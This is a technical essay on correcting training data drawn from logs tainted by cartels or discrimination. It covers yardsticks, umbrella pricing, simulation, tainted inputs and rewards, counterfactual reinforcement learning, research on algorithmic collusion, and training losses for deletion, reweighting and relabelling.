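A yardstick fails if the misconduct also changed the comparator's behaviour. When a cartel raises its prices, competitors outside it can raise theirs without losing customers, which is called umbrella pricing. In the two-seller example, an independent seller facing the cartel price of 55 charges 37, which is 12 above the competitive price. A designer who used that seller as the yardstick would estimate an overcharge of 18 instead of 30. Difference-in-differences does not help, because the outsider's price also rose by 12 when the cartel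 began.

The Spanish data may contain such an effect. Jiménez and colleagues estimate that prices of brands outside the cartel, such as Suzuki and Land Rover, rose by 11.3% in Spain, which is more than their estimate for the members. They urge caution because they had very few observations of these brands. If the figure is right, an analyst who used only these brands for comparison would have concluded that the cartel lowered its members' prices by about 2%. When the researchers added the outsiders to their own comparison group, their estimate for the members barely changed, but this was a weak test because it added only 108 observations to more than 23,000.

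*A Study of Umbrella Damages from Bid-Rigging* (Caoui, 2021) provides more detailed evidence. Dairies around Dallas and Fort Worth rigged bids to supply milk to Texas schools. Pure Milk, the largest supplier outside the cartel, mostly bid near its plant in Waco, where the authorities found no cartel. It also bid against the cartel in 33 auctions. After adjusting for distance to the schools, contract size, the price of raw milk and other factors, Caoui found that Pure Milk bid 6.2% higher when it faced the cartel. A comparison of closely matched auctions gave 6.8%, though with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Caoui also estimated that when Pure Milk won, the school district's loss was at least 35% of its loss when the cartel won.

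Officials announced all bids publicly, so Pure Milk could learn what price it had to beat without knowing that a cartel existed. The auctions were also sealed-bid, and the winner received the price it had bid, so a supplier with weaker competition could profitably ask for more. In an open auction where the price falls until one bidder remains, a supplier does best to stay in until the price reaches its own cost, whoever its rivals are. An outsider's decisions about when to drop out would then still be a benchmark unaffected by the cartel.

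European law recognises umbrella pricing as a possible harm. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Kone AG and Others v ÖBB-Infrastruktur AG* (2014). A subsidiary of the Austrian railways had bought lifts and escalators from firms outside a lift cartel. It sued the cartel's members for about €1.8 million, arguing that the outsiders had charged more because of the cartel. Austrian law ruled out such claims because the outsiders had set their prices independently. The Court held that national law may not exclude them categorically, since even an independent seller bases its price on a market price that the cartel has distorted. Claimants must still show that the cartel was liable to cause umbrella pricing in that market and that its members could not ignore this. The Court left the Austrian courts to decide whether these conditions were met. In the United States,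 according to Caoui, courts have disagreed on whether such buyers can sue.

For training data, the important point is that an actor can behave lawfully and still be a tainted yardstick. The same problem probably arises in other logs, although this is an inference from the cartel cases:

- **Shared training:** A manager who taught loan officers at one branch to discriminate may have trained those at the next branch too. No investigator may ever have examined the second branch.
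- **Competition:** If some salespeople mis-sell a product and their employer sets everyone's quota from average sales, honest colleagues may become pushier than they would otherwise have been.
- **Displaced cases:** If one bank unlawfully rejects creditworthy applicants from a minority group, many will apply to its neighbour. The neighbour's approval rate for that group will be unusually high, and a model that learned this rate without the applicants' financial details would approve too many people elsewhere.

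A designer can reduce contamination by choosing peers that share no managers, customers or competitors with the wrongdoers, but such peers are usually less similar in other ways. Comparing near peers with distant ones may help reveal contamination, which the designer should suspect if only the near peers changed their behaviour when the misconduct began.

### Averages and convenient comparators

An average over several groups can give wrong targets for all of them. In *Quantifying harm in the presence of heterogeneous effects of an infringement*, Ball, Cattaneo and colleagues (2025) describe an imaginary cartel that sells equal amounts of two kinds of flour. It overcharges by €0.10 a kilo on regular flour and €0.30 on wholemeal, so the average is €0.20. After the cartel ends, regular flour makes up 80% of sales. A regression that controls for flour type but estimates a single overcharge gives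 €0.15, because the later sales also affect the weight each type receives.

If a designer subtracted €0.15 from every cartel price, the targets would be €0.05 too low for regular flour and €0.15 too high for wholemeal. Ball and colleagues recommend estimating a separate overcharge for each type. When nobody knows which groups differ, they suggest causal forests, a machine-learning method that searches for groups with different effects. Causal forests need a lot of data, and their results can be hard to interpret. Pooled yardsticks have the same problem as a single overcharge. If city lenders approve 70% of applicants in some income band and rural lenders approve 50%, a target of 60% is too low for city lenders and too high for rural ones.

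Analysts can also choose the comparator that gives the answer they want. In *Testing for Price-Fixing Effects*, Gilbert presents difference-in-differences as a partial remedy for a related problem, because it needs fewer control variables and so gives a dishonest expert fewer to choose from. But Gilbert concedes that the expert can search among comparable industries instead, and thinks the method is most promising where few such industries exist. This selection can bias the target even if each comparator is unbiased. Suppose ten unbiased comparators give targets with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten will be too high by about 1.5 on average, and a firm that profits from high prices has a reason to prefer it.

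Gilbert suggests accepting a result only if different methods agree, which would produce fewer clear findings but better ones. For training targets, the designer could write down the criteria for selecting comparators before looking at the tainted records, then compute targets from every comparator that meets them. The designer could also use a synthetic comparator, a weighted average of several markets. The weights should be chosen by how well the average tracks the tainted actor in its clean period, not by the target it produces.

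### Simulating lawful conduct

When there is no clean period and no suitable peer, economists can simulate the but-for world. The consultancy NERA, summarising an article by Nicola Tosini and Felix Bönisch, describes three steps:

1. Specify how customers respond to prices, what the product costs to make, and how sellers compete, for example by setting prices or quantities.
2. Choose the model's parameters so that it reproduces the observed outcomes.
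3. Calculate what would happen if the sellers competed, and compare this with what happened under the cartel.

The second step can be impossible with cartel records alone. Suppose that an analyst has records of the two sellers only from the cartel period. Both charge 55 when cost is 10, and both charge 60 when cost rises to 20. Each sells 45 units at the lower price and 40 at the higher one. These records show that each seller loses one sale when both prices rise by 1. They do not show what happens when only one seller raises its price. If that seller loses b sales and its rival gains b − 1, the model fits the log perfectly for every b of 1 or more. The competitive price at a cost of 10 is then

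p = (100 + 10b)/(b + 1)

| Sales lost when only one seller raises its price by 1 (b) | Simulated competitive price |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55 |
| 3 | 32.5 |
| 5 (true value) | 25 |
| 9 | 19 |

A perfect fit to the log is therefore no evidence that a simulated target is right. A single week in which the sellers charged different prices would be enough to determine b. If one charged 54 at a cost of 10 while the other stayed at 55, sales of 50 and 41 units respectively would show that b is 5. The model would then give a target of (100 + 5 × cost)/6 for every cost level.

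An outsider's prices can help estimate the competitive price, even though they are a poor benchmark themselves. As long as cost stays at 10, an independent seller's price rises by 0.4 for each increase of 1 in its rival's price. Extending that line down from 37 to the point where both prices are equal gives a competitive price of 25. This calculation assumes that the outsider and the cartel member have the same costs and demand, and that the line stays straight far below any price in the log.

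Some assumptions in a market model are difficult to check even with good data, including whether sellers compete by setting prices or quantities and how curved demand is. The curvature of demand describes how customers' price sensitivity changes as the price rises, and it determines how much of a cost increase sellers pass on. A monopolist facing a straight-line demand curve raises its price by half of any increase in unit cost. If demand instead falls by 2% for every 1% rise in price, at all prices, the monopolist raises its price by twice the increase. Two market models could therefore produce the same lawful price at today's costs but very different target prices when costs change.

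Caoui's study of school milk shows how much easier the task is with some clean data. In a sealed-bid auction, a supplier weighs the profit from a higher bid against the smaller chance of winning. Its best bid b therefore reveals its cost c:

c = b − (1 − G(b)) / (n · g(b))

Here n is the number of rivals, G(b) is the probability that any one rival bids below b, and g(b) is the corresponding density, which measures how common bids near b are. For example, if there are two rivals whose bids are spread evenly between 10 and 16 cents, a bid of 12 implies a cost of 12 − 4/2 = 10. If the two rivals collude and enter only one serious bid, from one of them chosen at random, the bidder outside the cartel faces one competitor instead of two, and its best bid at the same cost rises from 12 to 13.

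Caoui estimated costs by applying the formula to auctions in the Waco and San Antonio areas, where suppliers apparently competed, because many of the cartel's own bids were cover bids. He had to assume that, after adjusting for the contract, suppliers' costs followed the same distribution in all the areas. He then simulated auctions in which an outsider faced a cartel. He did not know how the cartel chose which member would bid seriously, so he simulated two extremes. The outsider's winning bids were 1.6% above the competitive level if the member with the lowest cost always bid seriously, and 6.4% above it if the cartel chose at random.

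### Cost-based targets

A simpler approach is to add a reasonable margin to the cost of each unit. The CNMC suggests taking the margin from law-abiding firms in the same industry, from periods when the infringer was complying with the law, from similar markets or from an economic model. This method avoids modelling demand, but it requires detailed cost records and a defensible way to divide shared costs, such as head office expenses, among products. It also assumes that the recorded costs are what they would have been under competition. Cartel members under little pressure to be efficient may have higher costs, and targets based on those costs would be too high.

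The target also depends on how the designer expresses the margin. In the clean weeks of the 100-week example, the average cost is 5 and the average price is 20. A designer could describe this as a margin of 15 per unit or as a price of four times cost. At a cost of 6, the fixed margin gives a target of 21 and the multiple gives 24. The lawful price is 22, so neither is right, and a designer without other evidence could not tell which is closer. If the margin comes from another firm, the designer also faces all the difficulties of choosing a yardstick.

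### Reporting a range

Where several assumptions are plausible, an expert can report a range. The CNMC recommends repeating the calculation with changes to the most disputed assumptions. If methods give very different answers, it advises finding out why, then choosing the best-supported one or combining those without serious flaws, rather than simply averaging them all. A range still rests on the assumption that the truth lies within the set of models the expert tried. Caoui's range of 1.6% to 6.4%, for example, covers uncertainty about how the cartel chose its bidder, but not a possible difference in costs between the areas.

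A German court has gone further in relying on ranges. DLA Piper's *OLG Stuttgart introduces a novel approach to cartel damages estimation in Germany* (2025) describes a judgment of 20 November 2025 on a price-fixing cartel in bathroom fittings that lasted from 1992 to 2004. Such cases in Germany had usually involved detailed expert evidence, which made them slow and costly. Noerr's *Private enforcement* (2026) reports that the Stuttgart court instead drew on studies pooling results from many past cartels. The law journal WuW summarises the court's approach as an "estimation corridor" of 5–25%. The court also used a simulation to estimate how much of the overcharge buyers had passed on to their own customers. According to NERA, it assumed the curvature of demand instead of estimating it.

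Other German courts have used different methods. SZA's *Wichtige Entwicklungen im deutschen Kartellrecht im 1. Halbjahr 2026* (2026) describes the case law of Germany's highest court on the Stuttgart model as still developing. The CNMC says that average percentages from earlier cartels can serve as a reference, but warns that applying them automatically can cause significant errors.

A range is most useful to a designer for deciding whether to correct a record at all. If the overcharge is between 5% and 25% of the but-for price, a recorded price of 26 implies a target between 20.8 and 24.8. Every value in that range is closer to the lawful price of 22 than the recorded price is, so even a crude correction would improve the data. For the two sellers, the simulated price could be anywhere from just above 10 to 55 if b is unknown. That range includes the cartel price itself, so the log gives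 no basis for a corrected target. The designer should then exclude those records or set the target by an explicit rule, such as a price ceiling.

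## Correcting inputs and rewards that the misconduct changed

The before-after and yardstick methods replace a recorded action with a lawful one and leave the rest of the record unchanged. But misconduct can also change the circumstances that a model uses as inputs and the profits or other results that a learner uses as rewards. If a cartel closes factories, for example, the low capacity looks like an ordinary reason for a high price, and a target price calculated from that capacity will be too high.

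### Tainted covariates

A tainted covariate is an explanatory input that the misconduct itself changed. McCrary and Rubinfeld assume there are none and warn that, if there are any, neither forecasting nor the basic dummy-variable approach is appropriate. An input that differed during the misconduct for unrelated reasons is not tainted. In the 100-week example, cost was higher in the cartel weeks for such reasons, so a model should account for cost.

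Suppose that the lawful price in that example also depends on how much the industry can produce:

price = 10 + 2 × cost + 0.2 × (100 − capacity)

Capacity is normally about 100 and varies a little with repairs. The cartel closes plants until capacity is 90, which raises the price by 2, and its members agree to add another 2. At a cost of 6, the recorded price is 26, and without the cartel it would have been 22. The causes of the price form a small diagram:

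- cartel → agreed increase → price
- cartel → plant closures → lower capacity → price
- cost → price

A model that controls for capacity compares weeks with the same capacity, so it leaves out the part of the misconduct's effect on price that came through the plant closures. Fitted to the clean weeks and given the recorded capacity of 90, it predicts a price of 24. This target is 2 too high and misses half of the overcharge. Tests on the clean weeks would not reveal the error, because the equation is correct and only the input is wrong.

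Performance ratings cause the same problem in employment cases. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for American judges, quotes a ruling that a pay analysis should begin by specifying all the "legitimate" factors that could explain differences between men and women. Ratings look legitimate, but the manager accused of discrimination may have written them. Suppose an employer's formula for pay, in thousands of dollars, is 30 + 5 × rating. A manager rates women one point lower than their work deserves and then pays them 2 less than the formula. A woman whose work deserves a 4 gets a 3 and earns 43, while a man who does equally good work earns 50. The diagram is:

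- manager's bias → pay
- manager's bias → rating → pay
- quality of work → rating → pay

Suppose a woman earns 43 but would have earned 50 without discrimination, which also lowered her performance rating to 3. An analyst who controls for ratings compares her with men rated 3, who earn 45, and finds a gap of 2 instead of 7. Adding 2 to her pay in the data would train the model to pay her 45 instead of 50. Academic rank can hide discrimination in professors' pay in the same way if promotions were also discriminatory.

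American regulators have tried to deal with this problem when analysing pay. The Federal Register (2006) sets out how the Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs would analyse contractors' pay. The office counted performance as a legitimate factor, but planned to investigate whether discrimination had tainted any factor and to exclude any that were tainted. Under its earlier proposal, in the Federal Register (2004), it could reject a factor that employers had used, but only "upon proof" of taint. The office later rescinded the standards, but Crowell & Moring's *New OFCCP Compensation "Guidance" Offers Little to Guide Contractors* reports that staff were also to test factors before including them under the office's new guidelines. Requiring proof makes sense when the analysis may lead to an accusation, but a designer of training data accuses nobody, so a well-founded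 suspicion about a factor is reason enough to look for a substitute.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to leave out the tainted input. If repairs are unrelated to cost, a model fitted to the clean weeks with cost alone gives 10 + 2 × cost, so the target at a cost of 6 is correctly 22. But the model can no longer account for lawful changes in capacity. If a storm closed 5 units of capacity in one cartel week, the lawful price would have been 23, but the target would still be 22. Leaving out ratings does more damage, because good and poor workers in the same job would have the same target pay.

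A designer can instead replace the input with its but-for value. In the storm week, but-for capacity is 95, which gives the correct target of 23. McCrary and Rubinfeld note that forecasting then needs a more complex model, which must also supply "taint-free" values of the inputs. Estimating those values adds another source of error. In the example, each unit of error in but-for capacity changes the target by 0.2. For ratings, the designer might use output records or another manager's assessment of the same people. Adding a point to every woman's rating would work only if the manager had marked all women down equally, which the designer cannot tell from the ratings alone.

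The corrected input also has to go into the training data. If the woman's target pay of 50 is still paired with her recorded rating of 3, a model that doesn't know employees' sex will learn that a rating of 3 is worth somewhere between 45 and 50, and will overpay men who deserve a 3. Her target should be paired with a rating of 4. If the same manager still writes the ratings when the model is in use, somebody has to correct those as well.

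A third option is an instrument, a variable that changes the tainted input but is unaffected by the misconduct and influences the outcome only through that input. Suppose capacity never varied in the clean weeks, so the designer has to learn its effect on prices from the cartel weeks. When the cartel closed plants, it also raised its agreed price increase by 0.2 for every unit of capacity closed. An ordinary regression would attribute that extra increase to the lost capacity and estimate an effect of 0.4 per unit instead of 0.2. Storms could serve as an instrument. If a storm closes 5 units on average and prices are 1 higher in storm weeks, the effect is 1/5, or 0.2 per unit.

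This fails if storms also increase demand, or if the cartel uses them as an excuse to make the agreed increase larger. Storms are rare, so the estimate may be imprecise. Even a perfect instrument can identify only how capacity affects price, so the designer still has to work out what capacity would have been without the cartel.

### When misconduct changes later situations

In a sequence of decisions, each action helps determine the next situation. Suppose a designer has a log of the two sellers from the cartel period only. The rival's price in it is always about 55, and the designer corrects the target for that input to 37. If the rival then competes too, the next prices the model receives as input are 29.8 and 25.8. The log contains no prices like these, so correcting its actions one at a time cannot show the model how to respond to them.

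Where earlier misconduct changed the recorded situations, a designer can rebuild them in order:

1. Fit a model that predicts the next situation from the current situation and action.
2. For each step in the log, subtract the prediction from what actually happened. The remainder reflects chance and anything else the model leaves out.
3. Predict the step again, starting from the but-for situation and using the lawful action.
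4. Add the remainder, and use the result as the starting point for the next step.

For example, suppose the number of regular customers a seller has next week, in thousands, is 0.8 × this week's number + 40 − price, plus random variation. The lawful price is 20, but the seller charges the cartel price of 24.

| Customers (thousands) | Start | After one week | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 100 | 97 | 92.6 |
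| Due to chance | – | +1 | −1 |
| But-for | 100 | 101 | 99.8 |

If the designer corrected only the second week's price and started from the recorded 97, the estimate for the end of that week would be 96.6, which would still include most of the first week's loss. After many weeks at the cartel price, the seller has about 80,000 customers, compared with about 100,000 had it charged the lawful price.

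The closest published method comes from research on fairness. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, estimate the situations a person would have been in as a member of a different group:

ŝₜ(z′) = sₜ − μ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, z) + μ(ŝₜ₋₁(z′), aₜ₋₁, z′)

Here sₜ is the recorded situation at time t, aₜ₋₁ the previous action, z the person's actual group and z′ the other group. The function μ is the fitted prediction, and a hat marks an estimate. The method corrects rewards in the same way, and an ordinary offline learner can then use the new data. In use, the trained policy has to store the latest estimated situations, because it calculates the next ones from them.

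Both predictions in the formula use the recorded action, because Wang and colleagues change the person's group but hold past actions fixed. To remove misconduct, a designer would have to use the lawful action in the second prediction, as in step 3. This adaptation is an inference from their work, and they did not test it. It is also harder, because the log may contain few lawful actions from which to learn μ.

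Adding the remainder back unchanged assumes that chance has the same effect in both worlds. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, relax this assumption by preserving a person's rank instead. If a patient's pain score is higher than 70% of scores from their own group in similar circumstances, the estimate is the score at the same rank in the other group.

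Both teams tested their methods on data from PowerED, a 12-week programme to reduce opioid misuse. Each week, a learning algorithm assigned each patient a short automated call, a longer one or a call with a counsellor. Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons, so an algorithm that relies on reported pain may give them fewer counsellor calls even if ethnicity is not one of its inputs. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' estimates of the share of decisions for 207 patients that would change if the patient belonged to the other group.

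| Training method | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Group left out | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Leaving out the group removed much of the unfairness. Correcting the situations usually removed more, but for sex it added more error than it removed. The comparison may favour the newer method, because Zhang and colleagues used their own method to estimate the true counterfactuals, which nobody can observe. The study also does not show which policy was best for patients. Choosing treatments at random scored about 57.0 on the reward scale, and no method scored above 57.5.

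A cartel's log would probably violate two of the assumptions. Wang and colleagues' method assumes that nothing outside the log influenced both the action and its result. PowerED met this condition because a program chose the treatments from recorded information alone. Cartel members, however, might raise prices after hearing at a meeting that demand was about to grow, and a model without that information would overestimate customers' tolerance for high prices. The method also needs a log that covers the relevant situations and actions well. The theoretical limit on the learned policy's loss of reward loosens as coverage thins and as errors in the estimated situations grow.

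### Misread demand

Rewards need correcting too. Each of the two sellers earns 1,125 when they compete and 2,025 in the cartel. If a designer changes the recorded price from 55 to 25 but leaves the profit at 2,025, the learner will attribute the cartel's profit to the lawful price. Recalculating the profit at the lawful prices gives 1,125, but a learner that compares this with the profits in the remaining cartel records will prefer the price of 55.

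The reward should be the profit that a seller would earn by acting alone, which a log of matching prices does not show. Each seller's sales are 100 − 5p + 4r, where p is its own price and r its rival's. Because r equals p throughout the log, recorded sales always equal 100 − p, so raising the price by 1 appears to lose one sale instead of five. With a unit cost of 10, a learner that relies on this apparent demand maximises (p − 10)(100 − p) and chooses 55, the cartel price, although nobody told it to collude.

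The error depends on how closely the rival's price follows the seller's own. If a regression predicts sales from the seller's own price and omits the rival's, the estimated slope is

−5 + 4 × Cov(p, r)/Var(p)

The ratio Cov(p, r)/Var(p) is the average change in the rival's price when the seller's own price is 1 higher. Statisticians call the resulting error omitted-variable bias. Suppose that both prices average 55 in the log, and that the learner chooses the most profitable price on its estimated demand line:

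| Change in rival's price per unit of own price | Apparent sales lost per unit of own price | Price chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 40 |
| 0 | 5 | 37 |

Only in the last row does the learner find the best independent response to a rival charging 55.

Deleting the cartel weeks would not solve the problem. If the sellers compete and their common unit cost varies from week to week, they still all charge the same price, (100 + 5 × cost)/6, and each again sells 100 − p. A learner that estimates demand from this lawful log will also choose a price of 55 at a cost of 10, unless a penalty keeps it close to the recorded prices. A model trained by imitation would copy the lawful price of 25, so the danger comes from combining the log with a profit reward.

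Adding the rival's price to the regression helps only if the log includes weeks in which the two prices differ, for example because only one seller's wages rose. With enough such weeks, a regression on both prices can recover the coefficients 5 and 4, and the designer can calculate the reward as (p − 10)(100 − 5p + 4r). If the rival charges 25, this reward is highest when the seller also charges 25, and a seller charging 55 sells nothing.

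### Experiments with pricing algorithms

Researchers have studied how pricing programs reach high prices in experiments where the programs learn by setting prices themselves. None of the experiments below trained a model on the log of a real cartel.

The historical starting point is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020). They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation and updates one entry at a time. Two such programs competed in a simulated market, choosing among 15 prices and remembering only the previous period's prices. Their profit exceeded the competitive level by 70–90% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit. In the two-seller example, 80% would mean a profit of 1,845 instead of 1,125.

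The programs had learned to punish each other for cutting prices. If one did, the other cut its own price for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices. Programs without memory, which cannot punish, made only modest extra profits. Calvano and colleagues therefore distinguish collusion from high prices that result from a failure to optimise. They mention "collusion by mistake" in systems that ignore competitors when estimating demand, as happens in the misread-demand example.

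*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) shows how this mistake can arise without a cartel. Each simulated firm starts by setting random prices independently of the others. It then repeatedly fits a demand line to its own prices and sales and charges the price that looks most profitable. If the firms start with similar average prices, all on the same side of the competitive level, their prices end up above that level. The prices move in the same direction as the firms learn, so each firm underestimates how many sales it would lose by raising its price alone.

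Firms that all start from the same average price, with little random variation and a long time to learn, reach the monopoly price if they start below the competitive price or above the monopoly price. If they start between the two, they stay where they are. In simulations based on the rental market of Greater Boston, prices also rose quickly above the competitive level under a broad range of starting conditions.

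Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, reach a more reassuring conclusion about firms that keep experimenting. When sellers ignore their rivals' prices but keep varying their own at random, prices settle at the competitive level, although the experiments reduce their revenue. If the experiments fade too quickly, prices can settle almost anywhere between the competitive and collusive levels, or close to either. Sellers that account for rivals' prices learn the true demand and earn more than those that don't, so a seller has no lasting reason to ignore its rivals. These findings are compatible with Baek and colleagues' result because the firms in their model stop experimenting after the initial period. A model trained on a fixed log cannot experiment, so it depends on any independent price changes the log contains.

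Deliberate punishment takes longer to learn. At the midpoint of Calvano and colleagues' settings, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods, or about 97 years if prices change every hour. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used soft actor-critic, a newer method in which neural networks learn about similar prices together instead of one at a time. This method could reach collusion in about 50,000 periods, or just under six years. However, punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable in only 36% of the cases tested. In the others, a seller could usually gain by changing its price, but typically by only hundredths of a percent.

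Collusion learned with one rival may also fail with another. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) trained pairs of Q-learning programs and then matched each program with one from a different pair. With the same costs and demand as in training, average profits fell to about the competitive level. When the new rival had different costs, a profit-based measure of collusion fell by 72% on average. Each program had adapted to its training partner's particular strategy. Further learning slowly restored much of the collusion. Programs that could see only their own last price learned simpler strategies, some of which still worked with new rivals.

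These findings suggest that a model trained on a cartel's logs is more likely to pick up a simple habit of charging 55 than the cartel's punishments. A model that misreads demand learns this habit even if it knows nothing about the rival's strategy. A seller using such a model would soon notice the mistake if a rival charged 25 and took its customers. But if both sellers trained their models on similar logs, both would charge 55, and their new sales would seem to confirm the mistaken view of demand.

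### Which effect an estimator measures

Correcting a situation or reward requires an estimate of what the misconduct changed, and in a market each firm's conduct affects all the others. Demiroglu (2026), in *Which Policy Effects Do Causal Estimators Recover?*, tested common estimators in a simulated market where the true effects were known. Firms learned how much to produce, and some received a subsidy of 5 per unit. From the same starting point, Demiroglu simulated the market with no subsidy, with some firms subsidised, with all of them subsidised, and with one firm's subsidy switched. In markets of four firms, half of them subsidised, the effects on a firm's profit were:

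| Effect | Change in profit |
|---|---|
| Direct: one firm's subsidy, with its rivals' subsidies unchanged | 124.6 |
| Total effect on subsidised firms | 101.5 |
| Spillover on unsubsidised firms | −50.0 |
| Global: every firm subsidised, compared with none | 45.6 |

Comparing subsidised with unsubsidised firms gives 151.5, the total effect minus the spillover. When subsidies were assigned at random to the same share of firms in every market, difference-in-differences and two machine-learning estimators came within 1% of this figure, but overstated the global effect more than threefold.

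For a cartel covering the whole market, the but-for world corresponds to the global comparison, because it removes every member's misconduct. Comparing members with outsiders understates the overcharge because of umbrella pricing, in which outsiders raise their prices too. For the two sellers, it gave 18 instead of 30. This spillover usually has the opposite sign from the one in the subsidy experiment.

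Demiroglu could estimate the global effect only when the share of subsidised firms differed between markets and the estimator accounted for each firm's subsidised rivals. In markets of four to eight firms, the machine-learning estimates were then between 3% too low and 9% too high. When the subsidy depended on firms' costs and earlier profits, they were up to 25% too low. That case is closer to a cartel, since firms do not join cartels at random. In the same setting, difference-in-differences almost always found an effect, even when there was no subsidy.

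In less conclusive tests with 12 and 16 firms, where many markets had not settled, the estimates of the global effect were much too low or had the wrong sign. The study covers one type of subsidy in a simplified market, and its estimates rely on extrapolation because between 25% and 75% of the firms in each market received the subsidy. A designer with records from several markets should therefore look for some that had no cartel, rather than relying only on differences in how many firms took part in one.

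## Training on the corrected targets

Once a designer has marked the tainted records and estimated the lawful actions, they can train on the log in four ways: by deleting the tainted records, giving them less weight, replacing their actions with the estimated lawful ones, or using them as examples of what to avoid. These methods differ most when clean records are scarce.

### Four training losses

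Training adjusts a model to minimise a number called the loss. In imitation learning, let ℓ(s, a) measure how badly the model's output in situation s fits action a. It might be the squared distance between the output and the action, or −log π(a|s), which is small when the model gives that action a high probability. Training a model to copy the whole log means minimising the sum of ℓ(sᵢ, aᵢ) over all records i. As before, Mᵢ is 1 for a tainted record and 0 for a clean one, and ŷᵢ is the estimated but-for action.

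| Method | Loss | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Σ (1 − Mᵢ) ℓ(sᵢ, aᵢ) | Correct marks, and clean records in every relevant situation |
| Reweighting | Σ wᵢ ℓ(sᵢ, aᵢ), with wᵢ between 0 and 1 | A score for how likely each record is to be clean |
| Relabelling | Σ [(1 − Mᵢ) ℓ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + Mᵢ ℓ(sᵢ, ŷᵢ)] | Correct marks and a good estimate of the but-for action |
| Avoidance | Σ [(1 − Mᵢ) ℓ(sᵢ, aᵢ) − λ Mᵢ ℓ(sᵢ, aᵢ)] | Correct marks, and a suitable strength λ for the push away from tainted actions |

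In offline reinforcement learning, correcting the targets also changes the logged policy β, and a penalty keeps the learned policy close to β. If the relabelling is correct, β is lawful, so the penalty favours lawful conduct. The designer still has to correct the rewards.

### The methods on the 100-week example

Suppose that cost stays at 5, so the lawful price is 20 and the cartel price in weeks 61 to 100 is 24. With squared distance as the loss, the best single price is a weighted average of the recorded ones. If every clean week has a weight of 1 and every cartel week a weight of w, the model's excess over the lawful price is

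4 × 40w / (60 + 40w)

Copying everything sets w = 1 and gives an excess of 1.6, while deletion sets w = 0 and gives none. Avoidance makes w negative. The model then charges 18 at λ = 0.5, which is 2 too low, and 12 at λ = 1. From λ = 1.5 upwards, no price minimises the loss, because moving the price further below 24 always reduces it.

| Method | Excess with correct dates | Excess if the cartel is dated ten weeks late |
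|---|---|---|
| Copying everything | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Half weight for cartel weeks | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| Deletion | 0 | 0.57 |
| Relabelling | 0 | 0.57 |
| Avoidance, λ = 0.5 | −2.00 | −0.36 |

With the late date, relabelling leaves ten cartel weeks unchanged at 4 above the lawful price and gives the other thirty a target 0.57 too high, so the training targets are 0.57 too high on average. Avoidance comes closer to the lawful price with the late date than with the correct one, but only because two errors partly cancel.

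Deletion and relabelling give the same result here, as they do whenever the targets are predictions from a model that was fitted to the clean records and has the same form and inputs as the model being trained. The fitted model has the smallest possible error on the clean records and no error on the targets it produced. Training on the clean and relabelled records together therefore gives the same model as training on the clean records alone.

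Relabelling helps when the estimate adds information that the clean records lack. If cost was 5 in every clean week and 6 in every cartel week, deleting the cartel weeks leaves no records at a cost of 6. A model that copies the most similar remaining record would charge 20, which is 2 too low. But if a comparator's prices imply that the lawful price at a cost of 6 is 22, the cartel weeks can be kept and relabelled with that price, and a straight line fitted to all the targets gives the correct price, 10 + 2 × cost. Relabelling can also help when the final model is more flexible than the one that produced the targets. A neural network fitted only to the clean weeks may make erratic predictions at unfamiliar costs, and training on the relabelled weeks keeps its predictions near the estimated line there.

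Reweighting fails in a different way at a cost of 6. If every record at that cost is tainted, a flexible model will charge 26 there even if those records have a weight of only 0.01, because there are no clean records to offset them. Where there are clean records, a low weight reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If weeks 61 to 70 have half weight and the designer deletes the later weeks, the excess is still 0.31.

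Reweighting is most useful when nobody can mark the records with certainty, but a score learned without any marks can rank bad records above good ones. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) describes this problem in a method that estimates how expert each demonstrator is. The remedy is to have an expert check the predicted labels of five records and to reverse all the scores if most of those labels are wrong. Asking the expert a single question worked about as well. A log from a long-running cartel could easily cause such a reversal, because most of its records may be tainted and the cartel's prices may be more consistent than competitive ones.

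Poor relabelling can be worse than none. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) tests a method that replaces actions recorded while robots operated on their own. Removing a filter that discards inconsistent replacements cut success from 96.3% to 31.4% on one task and from 98.9% to 9.5% on another. On all four tasks tested, the unfiltered version did worse than training only on the actions people had supplied. Replacing each action with a set of acceptable ones also worked better than using a single exact target. A possible reason is that errors in the replacements enter the next version of the model, which then produces more of them. A designer who sets the but-for targets before training avoids that loop, but any errors in the targets themselves remain.

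### Learning what to avoid

The simple avoidance loss overshoots because it rewards any distance from the bad examples. Researchers have developed more careful versions for trajectories (sequences of situations and actions). They usually measure rule-breaking with a number they call a "cost", but "violation score" is clearer where sellers have costs too.

An early method was SafeDICE (2023), which gives bad examples negative weights in a mixture with unlabelled data and then imitates the result. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *UNIQ*, object that imitating this mixture may not lead to good behaviour when the quality of the unlabelled data is unknown. Their method instead maximises a statistical distance from the bad policy. It solves

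min over π and r of E_bad[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) + ψ(r)

Here r is a learned reward, E_bad[r] its average on the bad examples, and E_π[r] its average under the learned policy π. H(π) measures how varied the policy's actions are, and ψ keeps the reward from growing without limit. UNIQ searches for a reward that is low on the bad examples and a policy that earns a high reward. It then trains the policy to copy actions from the unlabelled log, giving more weight to those with a higher learned reward, so it still reweights the data despite its different objective.

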